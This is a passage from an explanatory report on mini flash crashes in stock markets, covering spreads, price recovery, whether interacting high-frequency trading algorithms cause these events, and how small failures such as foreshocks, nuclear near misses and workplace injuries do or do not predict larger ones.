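Henrichs and colleagues found that the largest price changes tended to go with small volumes, the reverse of what we would expect if very big orders were the main cause. They concluded that a lack of liquidity mattered most. However, part of this pattern may come from how they measured volume. They stopped counting once the price had moved more than 0.8%, which happens sooner in a large change, so the total is smaller.

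Their evidence on spreads avoids this problem. They measured the spread as a share of the best offer, a ratio that normally rises when liquidity falls, and tracked it for 400 observations before the start of each event and 400 after. On average, the spread began to widen before the price started its run. Individual events varied widely, and the trend was clear only in the average.

Golub and colleagues had found stable spreads in the minute before an event. Both results could be right. Golub and colleagues averaged quotes over tenths of a second, which could hide a very brief widening, while Henrichs and colleagues followed individual quotes. The two studies also covered different years and stocks.

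Henrichs and colleagues think cancelled orders probably open gaps in the order book, and an ordinary market order then moves the price across one of them. This would help explain why events cluster just after 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., when traders cancel many orders. It would also mean both people and programs could cause a mini flash crash. But the researchers had only the best quotes, not the full order books, so they couldn't see the cancellations behind the gaps.

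Some evidence of cancellations comes from the earlier period. In 38% of the events that Golub and colleagues studied, no trade took place at the best displayed quotes. They inferred that traders had already cancelled those quotes but the public feed had not yet updated. These events tended to be shorter and to involve fewer shares and trades, as one would expect if the order book was already nearly empty.

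The May 2010 crash also began in a thin order book, but the bids in the E-mini had been dwindling for hours. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so an order there could not have bypassed better bids elsewhere. Thin order books link the two kinds of failure more closely than the gap in Regulation NMS does.

### Spreads and quoted volume afterwards

The effects of a mini flash crash on a stock's liquidity can outlast the crash. Golub and colleagues compared average quotes in the minute before each event with those in the minute after.

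| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across all exchanges | 0.24% | 0.58% | +142% |
| Spread on the exchange where the event happened | 0.46% | 1.32% | +188% |
| Shares at the best bid across all exchanges | 1,575 | 1,272 | −19% |
| Shares at the best offer across all exchanges | 1,323 | 1,210 | −9% |
| Shares at the best bid on that exchange | 1,197 | 870 | −27% |
| Shares at the best offer on that exchange | 992 | 991 | 0% |

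Spreads stayed wide for the whole minute the study covered, so it doesn't show how long they took to return to normal. The effect was strongest on the exchange where the event happened, but quotes across all exchanges also got worse.

Bids shrank more than offers, even though slightly more than half of the events were price rises, which use up offers. This suggests that traders became more reluctant to buy after a sudden move in either direction. Golub and colleagues saw the larger drop in bids as a sign of selling pressure.

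Prices on different exchanges also became inconsistent. Normally the best offer across all exchanges is above the best bid. In the minute before an event, 8% of quotes broke this pattern, with a bid on one exchange equal to or above an offer on another. The share rose to 24% immediately after the event and returned to about 8% within the minute.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of a mini flash crash from those of whatever caused it. For example, alarming news could have led traders to cancel their bids, causing both the sudden fall and the wider spreads.

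### How far prices recover

Braun and colleagues measured recovery with a simple ratio:

recovery after n trades = (P_end − P_n) / (P_end − P_start)

P_start is the price at the start of the event, P_end is the price at its most extreme point, and P_n is the price of the nth trade after that. A ratio of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means the price is back where it started. If a stock drops from $20.00 to $19.70 and a later trade is at $19.94, the ratio is −0.24 / −0.30, or 0.8. The ratio is negative if the price keeps moving in the same direction, and above 1 if it rebounds past its starting point.

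In about a quarter of the events of 2007 and 2008, the price had recovered by at least 80% after a single trade. This surprised Braun and colleagues, because market orders usually have a lasting effect on prices.

The price may recover after one trade because a sweep of sell orders uses up the bids on an exchange but leaves its offers in place. The next buyer there may pay close to the original price, even if no new bids have arrived. This explanation would fit the finding that the number of shares at the best offer hardly changed. It would also mean that such a recovery doesn't prove that liquidity has returned.

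Many prices did not recover so quickly. The share of events with a recovery of less than 20% fell over the first 30 trades and then levelled off at about 30%. The price recovered completely within 100 trades in fewer than 40% of events. In about 2% of the falls, the price began to recover and then dropped again, which Braun and colleagues called an aftershock.

These results conflict with the usual description of a mini flash crash as a sudden price move that immediately reverses. Laly and Petitjean include a return to roughly the original price in their definition. Some prices may have stayed down because of real news, especially in the autumn of 2008. Others may have recovered later, since 100 trades in a busy stock can take very little time.

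Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns in 2014 and 2021. Most prices stayed at their extreme immediately after the event, and the share that had recovered little was almost the same at the 100th trade as at the 50th. In 2021, sudden rises were less likely to reverse than sudden falls. Henrichs and colleagues suggest that traders expected the market to continue climbing after the pandemic and were willing to keep trading at the higher prices.

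## Do interacting trading algorithms cause mini flash crashes?

Trading algorithms make some mini flash crashes worse, but there is little evidence that interactions among them start most of these events. The best-known theory that such interactions cause the crashes comes from Johnson and colleagues, who counted the 18,520 events. In 2012 they proposed that programs fast enough to trade within a fraction of a second tend to use the same few strategies, so many of them buy or sell at once. They published the theory in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. Later studies had data on which kinds of firm were trading, and their results only partly support the theory.

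### The change in event sizes below one second

Johnson and colleagues began with the sizes of the events. Price changes over longer periods roughly follow a power law, which means the frequency of changes of size x is proportional to x^(−α) for some constant α. If α were 3, changes of 4% would be one-eighth as common as changes of 2%. Very large changes are rare under a power law, but much more common than under a bell curve.

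They fitted a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted at least a certain time, then repeated the test with a shorter minimum time. The power law fitted very well when the minimum was more than one second, but the fit broke down as they included shorter events. The change came at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises.

Those times are close to the limits of human reactions. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and people often need about a second to notice and respond to a signal. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people and machines set prices together over longer periods, while machines alone set them over shorter ones. They suggested that the limit is lower for falls because most investors own stocks and react fastest to losses.

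The match with human reaction times is less close than it appears. The grandmaster needs 650 milliseconds just to notice the danger, and a trader would also have to send an order. People therefore can't have had much influence on a fall that lasted 700 milliseconds, yet the power law still fitted falls of that length.

Shortening the minimum time also makes the test more likely to detect a small departure from a power law, because short events are much more common than long ones and each step adds many of them to the sample. Johnson and colleagues reported the same change in other statistical measures, which makes it less likely that sample size explains all of it. But a real change in the sizes would show only that very short events differ from longer ones, not that crowding is the reason.

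### How the model works

To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues used a simulated market with N traders, or "agents", which can be people or programs. It works in four steps that repeat:

1. All agents see the same information, which is the direction of the last m price changes.
2. Each agent has two or more strategies. A strategy is a table that lists whether to buy or sell after every possible sequence of m changes.
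3. Each agent follows whichever of its strategies has done best recently, or stays out if none has done well enough.
4. The price rises if there are more buyers than sellers and falls if there are more sellers. The new change joins the sequence that all agents see.

If m is 3, there are eight possible sequences and 2^8, or 256, possible tables. Many of these tables give almost the same instructions, so the model counts only 2^(m+1) clearly different strategies, which is 16 in this case. The crucial quantity is the number of different strategies per agent:

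η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than agents, and few agents use the same one. When η is below 1, agents have to share strategies.

Sharing matters because independent decisions tend to cancel out. If 100 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the typical gap between the number of buyers and sellers is about 10, the square root of 100. If the same traders form eight equal groups and each group tosses one coin, the typical gap is about 35. Doubling the number of traders raises the gap by 41% if they toss separately, but doubles it if they still form eight groups.

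The model has a formula for each case, where σ is the standard deviation of the price changes, a measure of their typical size. For agents with two strategies each, the lowest value of σ when η is below 1 is:

σ = N × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / √(3 × 2^(m+1))

The highest value is √2 times larger. When η is above 1, the formula is approximately:

σ = √N × √(1 − N / 2^(m+1))

With a fixed memory, σ grows in proportion to N in the first case and roughly in proportion to √N in the second. Here are the results for 100 agents with a short memory and 100 with a long one.

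| | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (m) | 2 | 9 |
| Different strategies | 8 | 1,024 |
| Strategies per agent (η) | 0.08 | 10.24 |
| Agents per strategy | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| σ with 100 agents | 20.3 to 28.6 | 9.5 |
| σ with 200 agents | 40.5 to 57.3 | 12.7 |

Price changes are two to three times larger in the crowded market with 100 agents, and three to five times larger with 200. They are still smaller than the changes the coin-tossing groups would produce, partly because agents with opposite strategies cancel each other out.

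According to the first formula, prices become more volatile than independent traders would make them (σ > √N) only when η falls below a value somewhere between one-third and two-thirds, so crossing η = 1 is not enough. The second formula gives σ = 0 at η = 1, which does not match the first, and neither formula is reliable near that boundary. The model therefore distinguishes clearly between very crowded and uncrowded markets but describes the change from one to the other less exactly.

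### How the model produces a sudden fall

In the model, the price falls suddenly when many of the strategies in use respond to a particular sequence of price changes by selling. Suppose m is 3, the last three price changes were falls, and most of the strategies in use call for selling after three falls. The price falls again, so the last three changes are still all falls, and the same strategies call for more selling.

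This continues until the strategies that favour selling have lost their lead. Johnson and colleagues compare the process to a coiled spring unwinding. The price can rebound just as quickly after three rises if most agents also have a strong tendency to buy at that point. Otherwise, it stays down. The model can therefore produce a fall and recovery without any news, trading halt or outside buyer.

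Johnson and colleagues thought it might be possible to predict how long a real price fall would last by tracking which strategies had recently done well, but they left testing this for later work. They also suggested making events smaller by adding traders with different strategies. In the model, adding agents with random strategies reduces price changes by a factor of up to √2. Adding agents whose strategies oppose the most popular ones reduces them about tenfold, but this requires knowing which strategies are popular.

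### Why fast programs might crowd together

A program that has to act within milliseconds can't do much calculation. Johnson and Zhao argue in *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government's Foresight project, that such programs must be short and use little past data. In the model, that means a small m and few strategies. The firms also hire from the same pool of people, who have similar training and attend the same conferences. Because firms keep their strategies secret, they may not know that their competitors' programs work the same way.

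In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called the result a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

These are plausible reasons for crowding, but Johnson and colleagues did not measure the number of programs, their memory or their strategies in a real market. They inferred that η was below 1 from how fast the programs had to work. Johnson and Zhao call the model deliberately oversimplified. It has no order book, for example, so it can't represent traders cancelling their bids or one large order exhausting them.

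The theory also doesn't easily explain why Nanex counted less than a quarter as many events in 2010 as in 2008. HFTs still did a large share of the trading in 2010, so the theory would have to explain why their programs had become less crowded. Calmer markets and fuller order books are a simpler explanation for the decline.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that their results might have other explanations, and that choosing among them might require data on who made each trade.

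### Extreme moves in one stock and in many

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study with such data. It uses records of Nasdaq trades from 2008 and 2009 that show whether each side was an HFT. Nasdaq had identified 26 independent firms as HFTs. The accepted version of the paper, with its detailed results, is included in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers.

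The 45,200 events were ten-second price changes in 40 large stocks that were extreme even after adjusting for market-wide movements. Most were milder than mini flash crashes.

A trader takes liquidity by trading immediately with someone else's waiting order, and supplies liquidity when someone else trades with theirs. The study found that in an average extreme price move, high-frequency traders (HFTs) took 2,296 shares in the direction of the move and supplied 2,539 against it. Overall, they absorbed 243 shares of other traders' net buying or selling.

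This average combines two opposite patterns. HFTs absorbed 1,296 shares when only one of the 40 stocks had an extreme move, but added 549 shares per stock to the price pressure when two or more did in the same ten seconds. These simultaneous moves made up 57% of the sample.

| Stocks with an extreme move | Events | Average net HFT trading per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,295 shares against the move |
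| 2 | 7,326 | 55 shares against the move |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 shares with the move |
| 4 | 2,980 | 542 shares with the move |
| 5 | 2,210 | 288 shares with the move |
| 6 to 10 | 5,345 | 859 shares with the move |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 shares with the move |

The result for two stocks is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the change begins at three stocks. It comes mostly from HFTs supplying less liquidity. They also took fewer shares per stock when several stocks moved, but the amount they supplied fell by more.

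The size of the move did not have the same effect. HFTs absorbed 546 shares on average in the largest quarter of moves, compared with 116 in the smallest. When a day had several extreme moves in the same direction, HFTs absorbed pressure in the first four, did not reliably absorb it in the fifth through tenth, and added to it from the eleventh on.

Brogaard and colleagues think HFTs pull back because their risk grows when many stocks move together. They estimated how much HFTs could lose in the next ten seconds on the positions they had just taken. The estimate was $287 in intervals with no extreme move, $936 when one stock had an extreme move and more than $5,000 when more than ten did. The increase is large, but $5,000 is a small sum for 26 trading firms. The estimate covers only positions built up on one exchange in a few seconds, so it can't show that the firms were close to their risk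 limits.

HFTs normally take liquidity in the direction of a price change, and take more when the change is larger. After adjusting for the size of the change, Sokolov found that HFTs traded less than usual in the direction of these moves, even when several stocks moved at once, though the reduction was much greater when only one did. Their total trading therefore adds to moves in many stocks at once, but this does not mean that they become unusually aggressive.

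There was little sign that HFTs started the moves. In the ten seconds before an average move, they traded slightly against its direction, by 74 shares. When HFTs bought or sold more heavily in one direction, an extreme move in the next ten seconds was slightly less likely.

The evidence on who starts a move is weaker for mini flash crashes than for these slower moves. A chain reaction among programs could begin and end within one ten-second interval. Brogaard and colleagues also looked at the trading second by second and again found no switch to net buying or selling with the move, but they could not rule out one lasting a few milliseconds. Their data covered only trades on Nasdaq, which had 30% to 40% of the trading in these stocks. Two-thirds of the moves happened from September to November 2008, so the results may partly reflect the financial crisis.

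### Evidence from Britain and France

HFTs can also affect prices by cancelling orders, but data on trades alone do not show cancellations. Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority could see both. Their 2018 paper, *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, studied 40 sudden moves in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies. It excluded moves caused by news and moves that affected only one exchange. The initial fall or rise took less than a second in ten cases and up to 11 minutes in the others.

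They sorted firms into 33 HFTs, 29 "hybrid" firms and 190 others. The hybrids, mostly large investment banks, mainly trade for clients but may use technology similar to HFTs'. Hybrids contributed most to the moves by trading aggressively in the same direction. HFTs traded against the move at first and later joined it, trading much less aggressively than the hybrids.

HFTs also made prices less stable through their quotes. In moves lasting less than a second, they cancelled orders near the best price and replaced them only once the pressure had eased. In longer moves, they placed new orders further from the current price and sometimes moved existing ones there. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that this was likely to make the moves larger. HFTs can therefore add to the pressure by withdrawing some orders even while the orders they leave absorb it.

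The study can't show whether the banks' own algorithms were responsible for the aggressive trading. The orders could also have been client orders, including automatic stop-loss orders, or orders from other firms using a bank's connection to the exchange. The researchers thought HFTs were less likely to have placed them, because the HFTs they could identify behaved differently.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) could separate some of these possibilities in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* because their data showed whether a firm was trading for itself, for a client or as a market maker. The data covered 37 large French stocks in 2013. They found 148 crashes, with an average fall of 1.35% over 9.5 minutes. These crashes lasted hundreds of times longer than a typical mini flash crash, so they are better evidence about how firms respond to a fall than about what happens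 within a second.

Investment banks that used high-frequency trading started most of the selling, mainly on their own account. Prices usually settled below where they had begun, which suggests that the banks sold partly because they had information that the stock was overvalued. Their selling would have pushed the price down somewhat even if the algorithms had not interacted.

Whether the banks' market makers bought or sold depended on how many stocks were falling. In the 121 crashes in single stocks, they bought, but not enough to keep the price from falling too far. In the 27 crashes that involved more than one stock, they joined the selling. Slower traders bought the shares instead, mostly through limit orders they had placed long before the crash.

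The market makers had agreed with the exchange to keep quoting prices in return for lower fees and other payments. But the banks' market makers lost about €2,800 on average in each single-stock crash, and Bellia and colleagues estimated that supplying all the liquidity that sellers needed would have earned them only about €28. Fear of trading with better-informed sellers could explain why they stopped buying when many stocks fell, even if no risk limit forced them to.

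This supports the finding of Brogaard and colleagues that fast traders are less helpful when several stocks move together. But the 27 crashes happened on just two days, 14 on 17 April and 13 on 3 September. The April crashes probably followed bad news about the French economy and new budget cuts. Two days are too few to show how market makers usually behave.

The studies also define HFTs differently. Bellia and colleagues concluded that HFTs cause flash crashes, but they counted investment banks as HFTs. Brogaard and colleagues used Nasdaq's list, which left out large integrated firms, so they would have counted the same banks as non-HFTs. Part of the disagreement over whether HFTs start extreme moves is therefore about which firms are HFTs. The label matters less for Johnson and colleagues' theory, because a bank's program can join a crowd as easily as an independent firm's.

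### How the detection rule changes the verdict

A fall can count as extreme under one rule but not under another. Shares of the French engineering company Technip fell 2.35% over 15 minutes on 25 June 2013, and Bellia and colleagues counted this as a crash. But no ten-second change during the fall was unusually large for that day. The day's largest ten-second fall, 0.25%, came earlier, when the price was fluctuating with little overall change.

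Fixed ten-second intervals can also hide very short events. If a stock falls 2% and recovers most of the way within the same interval, the change from start to finish may be only 0.3%. Desagre and colleagues made this criticism of Brogaard and colleagues in a December 2019 draft. They pointed out that some of the recovery could be counted as part of the crash, and that an interval could end before the price reached its lowest point.

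Desagre, Laly and their co-authors studied 74 of the stocks in the same Nasdaq data, using the Nanex criterion and other rules. Their conclusions changed within five months.

In their July 2019 draft, Desagre and colleagues reported mostly favourable evidence about HFTs' behaviour during the crash itself. HFTs took significantly less liquidity in crashes during the first and last five minutes of the trading day. The reduction seemed larger when only one stock crashed than when several did, similar to the pattern Brogaard and colleagues found. But HFTs kept trading in the direction of the crash during the recovery, while other traders helped bring the price back.

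In December the researchers called the behaviour of high-frequency traders (HFTs) ambiguous. Measured by the number of shares they bought and sold, HFTs significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds. In a statistical model that included other factors, HFTs took less liquidity than usual. Both results can be right, since HFTs could add to a fall while trading less than they normally would during such a large price change.

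The December draft also found that HFTs took less liquidity than usual during extreme moves in large companies' stocks, but more in small companies' stocks. The main results of Brogaard and colleagues cover only large stocks, so they may make HFTs look more helpful than they are in the rest of the market.

The July draft compared each crash with the three trading days around it, while the December draft used 30 minutes. The researchers also changed some of their methods for finding events, so it isn't clear which change affected the conclusion most.

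In their published 2025 paper, Desagre and colleagues used a new rule that follows each run of price changes from beginning to end, instead of using a fixed interval. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders (HFTs) trigger the events, but found that HFTs make them worse by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling. This result is the most relevant to mini flash crashes because the rule captures the exact time of each event.

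The finding that HFTs are not the trigger is less certain. In the December 2019 draft, HFT activity just before an event was by far the best predictor of a mini flash crash. That may be because HFTs trade more when prices are volatile, which also makes crashes more likely. But the difference between the two versions is another reason not to treat either result as final.

In a more recent working paper, Kalaitzoglou and Arvanitis (2026) looked for interaction directly. They used the timing of trades to estimate which types of trader were active, and from this derived a measure of HFT "reflexivity", a term that usually refers to trading in response to earlier trading. The measure was highly correlated with sudden increases in volatility and with flash crashes. We would expect this if programs were reacting to each other, but a large outside order could also cause both the crash and a burst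 of reactions to it.

### What crowding could still explain

Much of the evidence that Johnson and colleagues gave for crowding also fits a simpler cause, a single order that runs through a thin order book. Such an order can fill within milliseconds, which would make very short events more common than longer ones. Traders can send these orders to buy or to sell, so rises and falls would be about equally common. A single order can also explain why some prices recover after one trade.

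Some events are too short for a chain reaction between algorithms. Desagre and colleagues describe a 2.12% jump in shares of the aluminium company Alcoa within one millisecond on 16 March 2009. The fastest traders on Nasdaq needed two or three milliseconds to respond to a new quote, so no program could have reacted to the start of the jump before it ended. Several programs might have responded simultaneously to an earlier signal, but a single order is a more natural explanation.

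Other events last long enough for algorithms to interact. Apple's shares fell 5.06% in 1,180 milliseconds on 22 January 2008, which is enough time for several hundred rounds of reaction. A single order could still have started the fall, with algorithms adding to it as the price dropped.

Braun and colleagues presented their large-order test as evidence against the crowding theory, since a crowd of programs should produce many small orders. They wrote in their preprint that most mini flash crashes were not primarily due to high-frequency trading. They wrote more cautiously in the published abstract that most are "not necessarily due to feedbacks" among high-frequency traders. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because a large first order does not rule out that high-frequency traders reacted to it.

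In about two-fifths of the events they studied, no single change in the best quote reached 0.5%. These are the best candidates for crowding, although one program splitting a large order into small pieces would leave a similar record. The power-law result also remains partly unexplained. The evidence on sweep orders and thin order books could explain why very short events differ from longer ones, but it doesn't show that single orders would produce the particular change in sizes that Johnson and colleagues found.

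Simultaneous events in several stocks are harder to explain with a single order. For example, in December 2008 there were eight sudden falls in the stocks of six energy companies within the same second. A firm selling a group of energy stocks could have caused them, but so could many programs responding to the same signal, such as a drop in the price of oil.

Crowding could also affect order cancellations, which the model leaves out. If many firms' programs withdraw their bids under similar conditions, the order book can empty even if the firms never sell together. In the British data, HFTs cancelled their best quotes during very fast price moves, and in the Nasdaq data, they supplied less liquidity when many stocks moved. On 6 May 2010, automatic limits stopped many market makers' programs at about the same time. This kind of crowding has better support than the theory of Johnson and colleagues,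 and it would mean that programs amplify crashes triggered by something else.

Properly testing whether interacting trading algorithms cause mini flash crashes would require complete order-book data that is timestamped to the millisecond or better and identifies the firm behind every order. Aquilina and colleagues had data close to this, but only 10 of their 40 events lasted less than a second.

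## When does a small failure give evidence about a large one?

A small failure can come before a large one without giving any warning of it. Four tests help to tell a real precursor from an event that merely came first:

- Precedence: the small failure happened before the large one.
- Prediction: the large failure was more likely after the small one than at other times.
- Shared mechanism: the same causes produced both.
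- Recognition: people could have understood the small failure in time to act on it.

Almost any common event will have happened shortly before a large failure, even if the two are unrelated. Small earthquakes happen somewhere in California nearly every day, so they precede days without a large earthquake as well as days with one. Knowing that a small one happened yesterday therefore does not help predict whether a large one will happen today.

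An event can also predict a disaster without sharing its causes. A factory with 5,000 workers has more cut fingers and more deaths than a factory with 50, because more people work there. The number of cuts predicts the number of deaths, but safer knives would not prevent the deaths.

An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Those episodes shared a mechanism with the disaster, but they were so common that a high level during any one start-up was poor evidence that an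 explosion would follow.

People can fail to recognize a small event as a precursor even when it passes the other tests. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan in March 2011, two days before the magnitude 9.1 earthquake that caused the tsunami. Nothing marked the smaller earthquake as a foreshock at the time. Seismologists called it the mainshock until the larger one struck, according to the US Geological Survey.

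### Measuring prediction with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if a disaster follows) / P(signal, if no disaster follows)

Suppose a market has a disaster on one trading day in 1,000, or about once every four years. Without any signal, the probability of a disaster tomorrow is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The three signals below are invented.

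| Signal | Days before a disaster that have it | Ordinary days that have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a disaster after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.105% |
| Occasional | 100% | 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Rare | 50% | 1% | 50 | 4.8% |

The constant signal appears before every disaster, but it raises the probability of one only from 0.1% to 0.105%, because it also appears on nearly all days without a disaster. Someone who looks back only from disasters might miss this. The rare signal is far more useful, even though it misses half of all disasters. It would still give about 20 false alarms for every disaster it caught, because disasters are so uncommon.

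Mini flash crashes averaged 14 a day, so a single one was little evidence that a larger failure was coming. A sudden change in their number could have been more informative.

The same arithmetic applies to the tower at Texas City. If the level was too high in at least three-quarters of harmless start-ups, the likelihood ratio was at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, so a high level could raise the odds of a disaster that morning by at most a third.

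A signal that appears almost every day can still reveal a lasting weakness. Suppose that fragile markets show a signal on 95% of days and sturdy ones on only 5%. A single day with the signal then gives a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of fragility, and three such days would give a ratio of 6,859 if the days were independent. The signal is nearly useless for deciding whether to stop trading tomorrow, but it is a strong reason to redesign the market. However, this comparison requires sturdy markets to observe, and often there is only one market of the kind in question.

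### Earthquakes

Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes will happen by counting small ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the two:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region over some period. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. If b is exactly 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region with 1,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more should have about 100 of magnitude 4 or more, ten of magnitude 5 or more, and one of magnitude 6 or more. These estimates are useful for deciding how strong to make buildings.

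The law does not predict when the next large earthquake will happen, and a single small earthquake is only weak evidence that a larger one will soon follow. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* puts the chance of a larger earthquake nearby within a week at about 5%. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) gives 6% within five days and 10 kilometres, for earthquakes of at least magnitude 3 in that region.

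Many of those larger earthquakes are still fairly small. The chance that one of at least magnitude 5 would follow was under 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, and about 6.5% after one of magnitude 5 or more. The larger earthquake was most likely to come within the first hour, which would leave little time to act.

*Prediction probabilities from foreshocks* (Agnew and Jones, 1991) points out that any earthquake raises the probability of a larger one nearby over the next few days. Small earthquakes are therefore evidence about large ones. Even a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake in one place within five days is far higher than usual. The likelihood ratio is high, but the starting probability is so low that most alarms would be false.

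The strength of this evidence also depends on what else could be producing the small events. *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities* adjusts the foreshock calculation for the many aftershocks that follow a large earthquake, using the Landers earthquake in California as its case. Each new tremor near a major fault is less likely to be a foreshock while aftershocks are common, and the probability rises again as aftershocks become less frequent.

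A quiet period is not reassuring either. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had no foreshocks, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past accidents alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead estimates how close each smaller event came to damaging a reactor's core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts. Part of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March.

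The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts take a computer model of the plant, set the failed equipment to "failed", and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would have failed too. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the crew then has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002. The event counts as a near miss with that probability even if the second generator worked.

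When equipment is broken for weeks but nothing happens that would require it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that time. If a broken pump raises the risk from 0.00001 to 0.0002 a year, and it stays broken for a tenth of a year, the fault adds 0.000019 to the probability of core damage.

The NRC sorts events by the result.

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Classification |
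|---|---|
| At least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Precursor |
| At least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | Important precursor |
| At least 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | Significant precursor |

The lowest threshold can be higher for events that begin with a reactor shutdown or loss of power, so that routine shutdowns do not count.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identifies precursors by looking for a mechanism through which an event could lead to core damage and estimating the probability of the remaining steps. An event can qualify even if no accident ever follows, so the NRC does not use the precedence test.

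One of the closest calls was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it with other pumps. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 0.4.

An event with a much lower rating can also deserve attention. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The NRC rates that event at 10⁻³. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse event met the tests of precedence and shared mechanism, but the programme that might have drawn attention to it did not yet exist.

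The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check of the method. The 28 events from June 1973 to January 1979 have probabilities of core damage that add up to about 0.9, so we would expect about one such accident. There was one, at Three Mile Island. For the 21 events after that accident, the latest in 2002, the probabilities add up to about 0.1, and none of these events damaged a core. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a single accident is a very small sample, two events make up most of the 0.9, and the programme rated the early events after the accident had happened.

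Counting precursors without weighting them by risk would be misleading, because their number could fall while total risk rose sharply. In 2024, US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's initial screening ruled out 141 of them, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the total risk.

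The results also depend on the model of the plant. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models only in 2017, and most still leave out fires or floods inside the plant. Analysts have to assess those separately and less precisely, even though the event with the highest probability on the NRC's list was a fire, at Browns Ferry. The method works best where engineers already know how an accident would unfold.

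### Injuries and deaths at work

In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major workplace injury, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion, which would be true only if minor accidents and deaths had similar causes.

Nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's data are lost. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele also noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. The general shape is less controversial. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds a triangle of some kind in most countries' accident statistics. But this shows only that minor accidents are more common than serious ones, which could be true even if the two have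 unrelated causes.

General Motors found signs of this in the late 1980s. Taubitz, then the company's global safety director, told Safety+Health that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. He said senior managers were hard to convince because they believed in the triangle.

The largest test of prediction covers 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested whether accidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. They first analyzed each type of accident alone, then all types together while adjusting for employees' working hours. A figure of 1.10 in the table means each additional accident raised the odds of a death by 10%.

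| Type of accident | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of accident predicted deaths when considered alone, so the triangle passed the simplest form of the prediction test. Most of the effect disappeared after the adjustment. Large mines, like the large factory with its cut fingers, have more accidents of every kind. The adjustment may also have removed some real effects, because different types of accident tend to occur at the same mines.

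Events without injuries still slightly predicted deaths after the adjustment, while ordinary injuries did not. In mining, these events include fires, gas explosions and roof falls. They may plausibly be better warnings than ordinary injuries such as sprained ankles, but the estimates are too close to establish that. The study tested only whether accidents predict deaths, not whether the two have the same causes.

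At its Texas City refinery, BP watched the wrong small failures. The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, and the CSB found that this gave BP a misleading picture of the risk of a major accident. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. Most workplace injuries come from simple accidents such as falls, and preventing falls does not prevent flammable liquid from escaping a tower.

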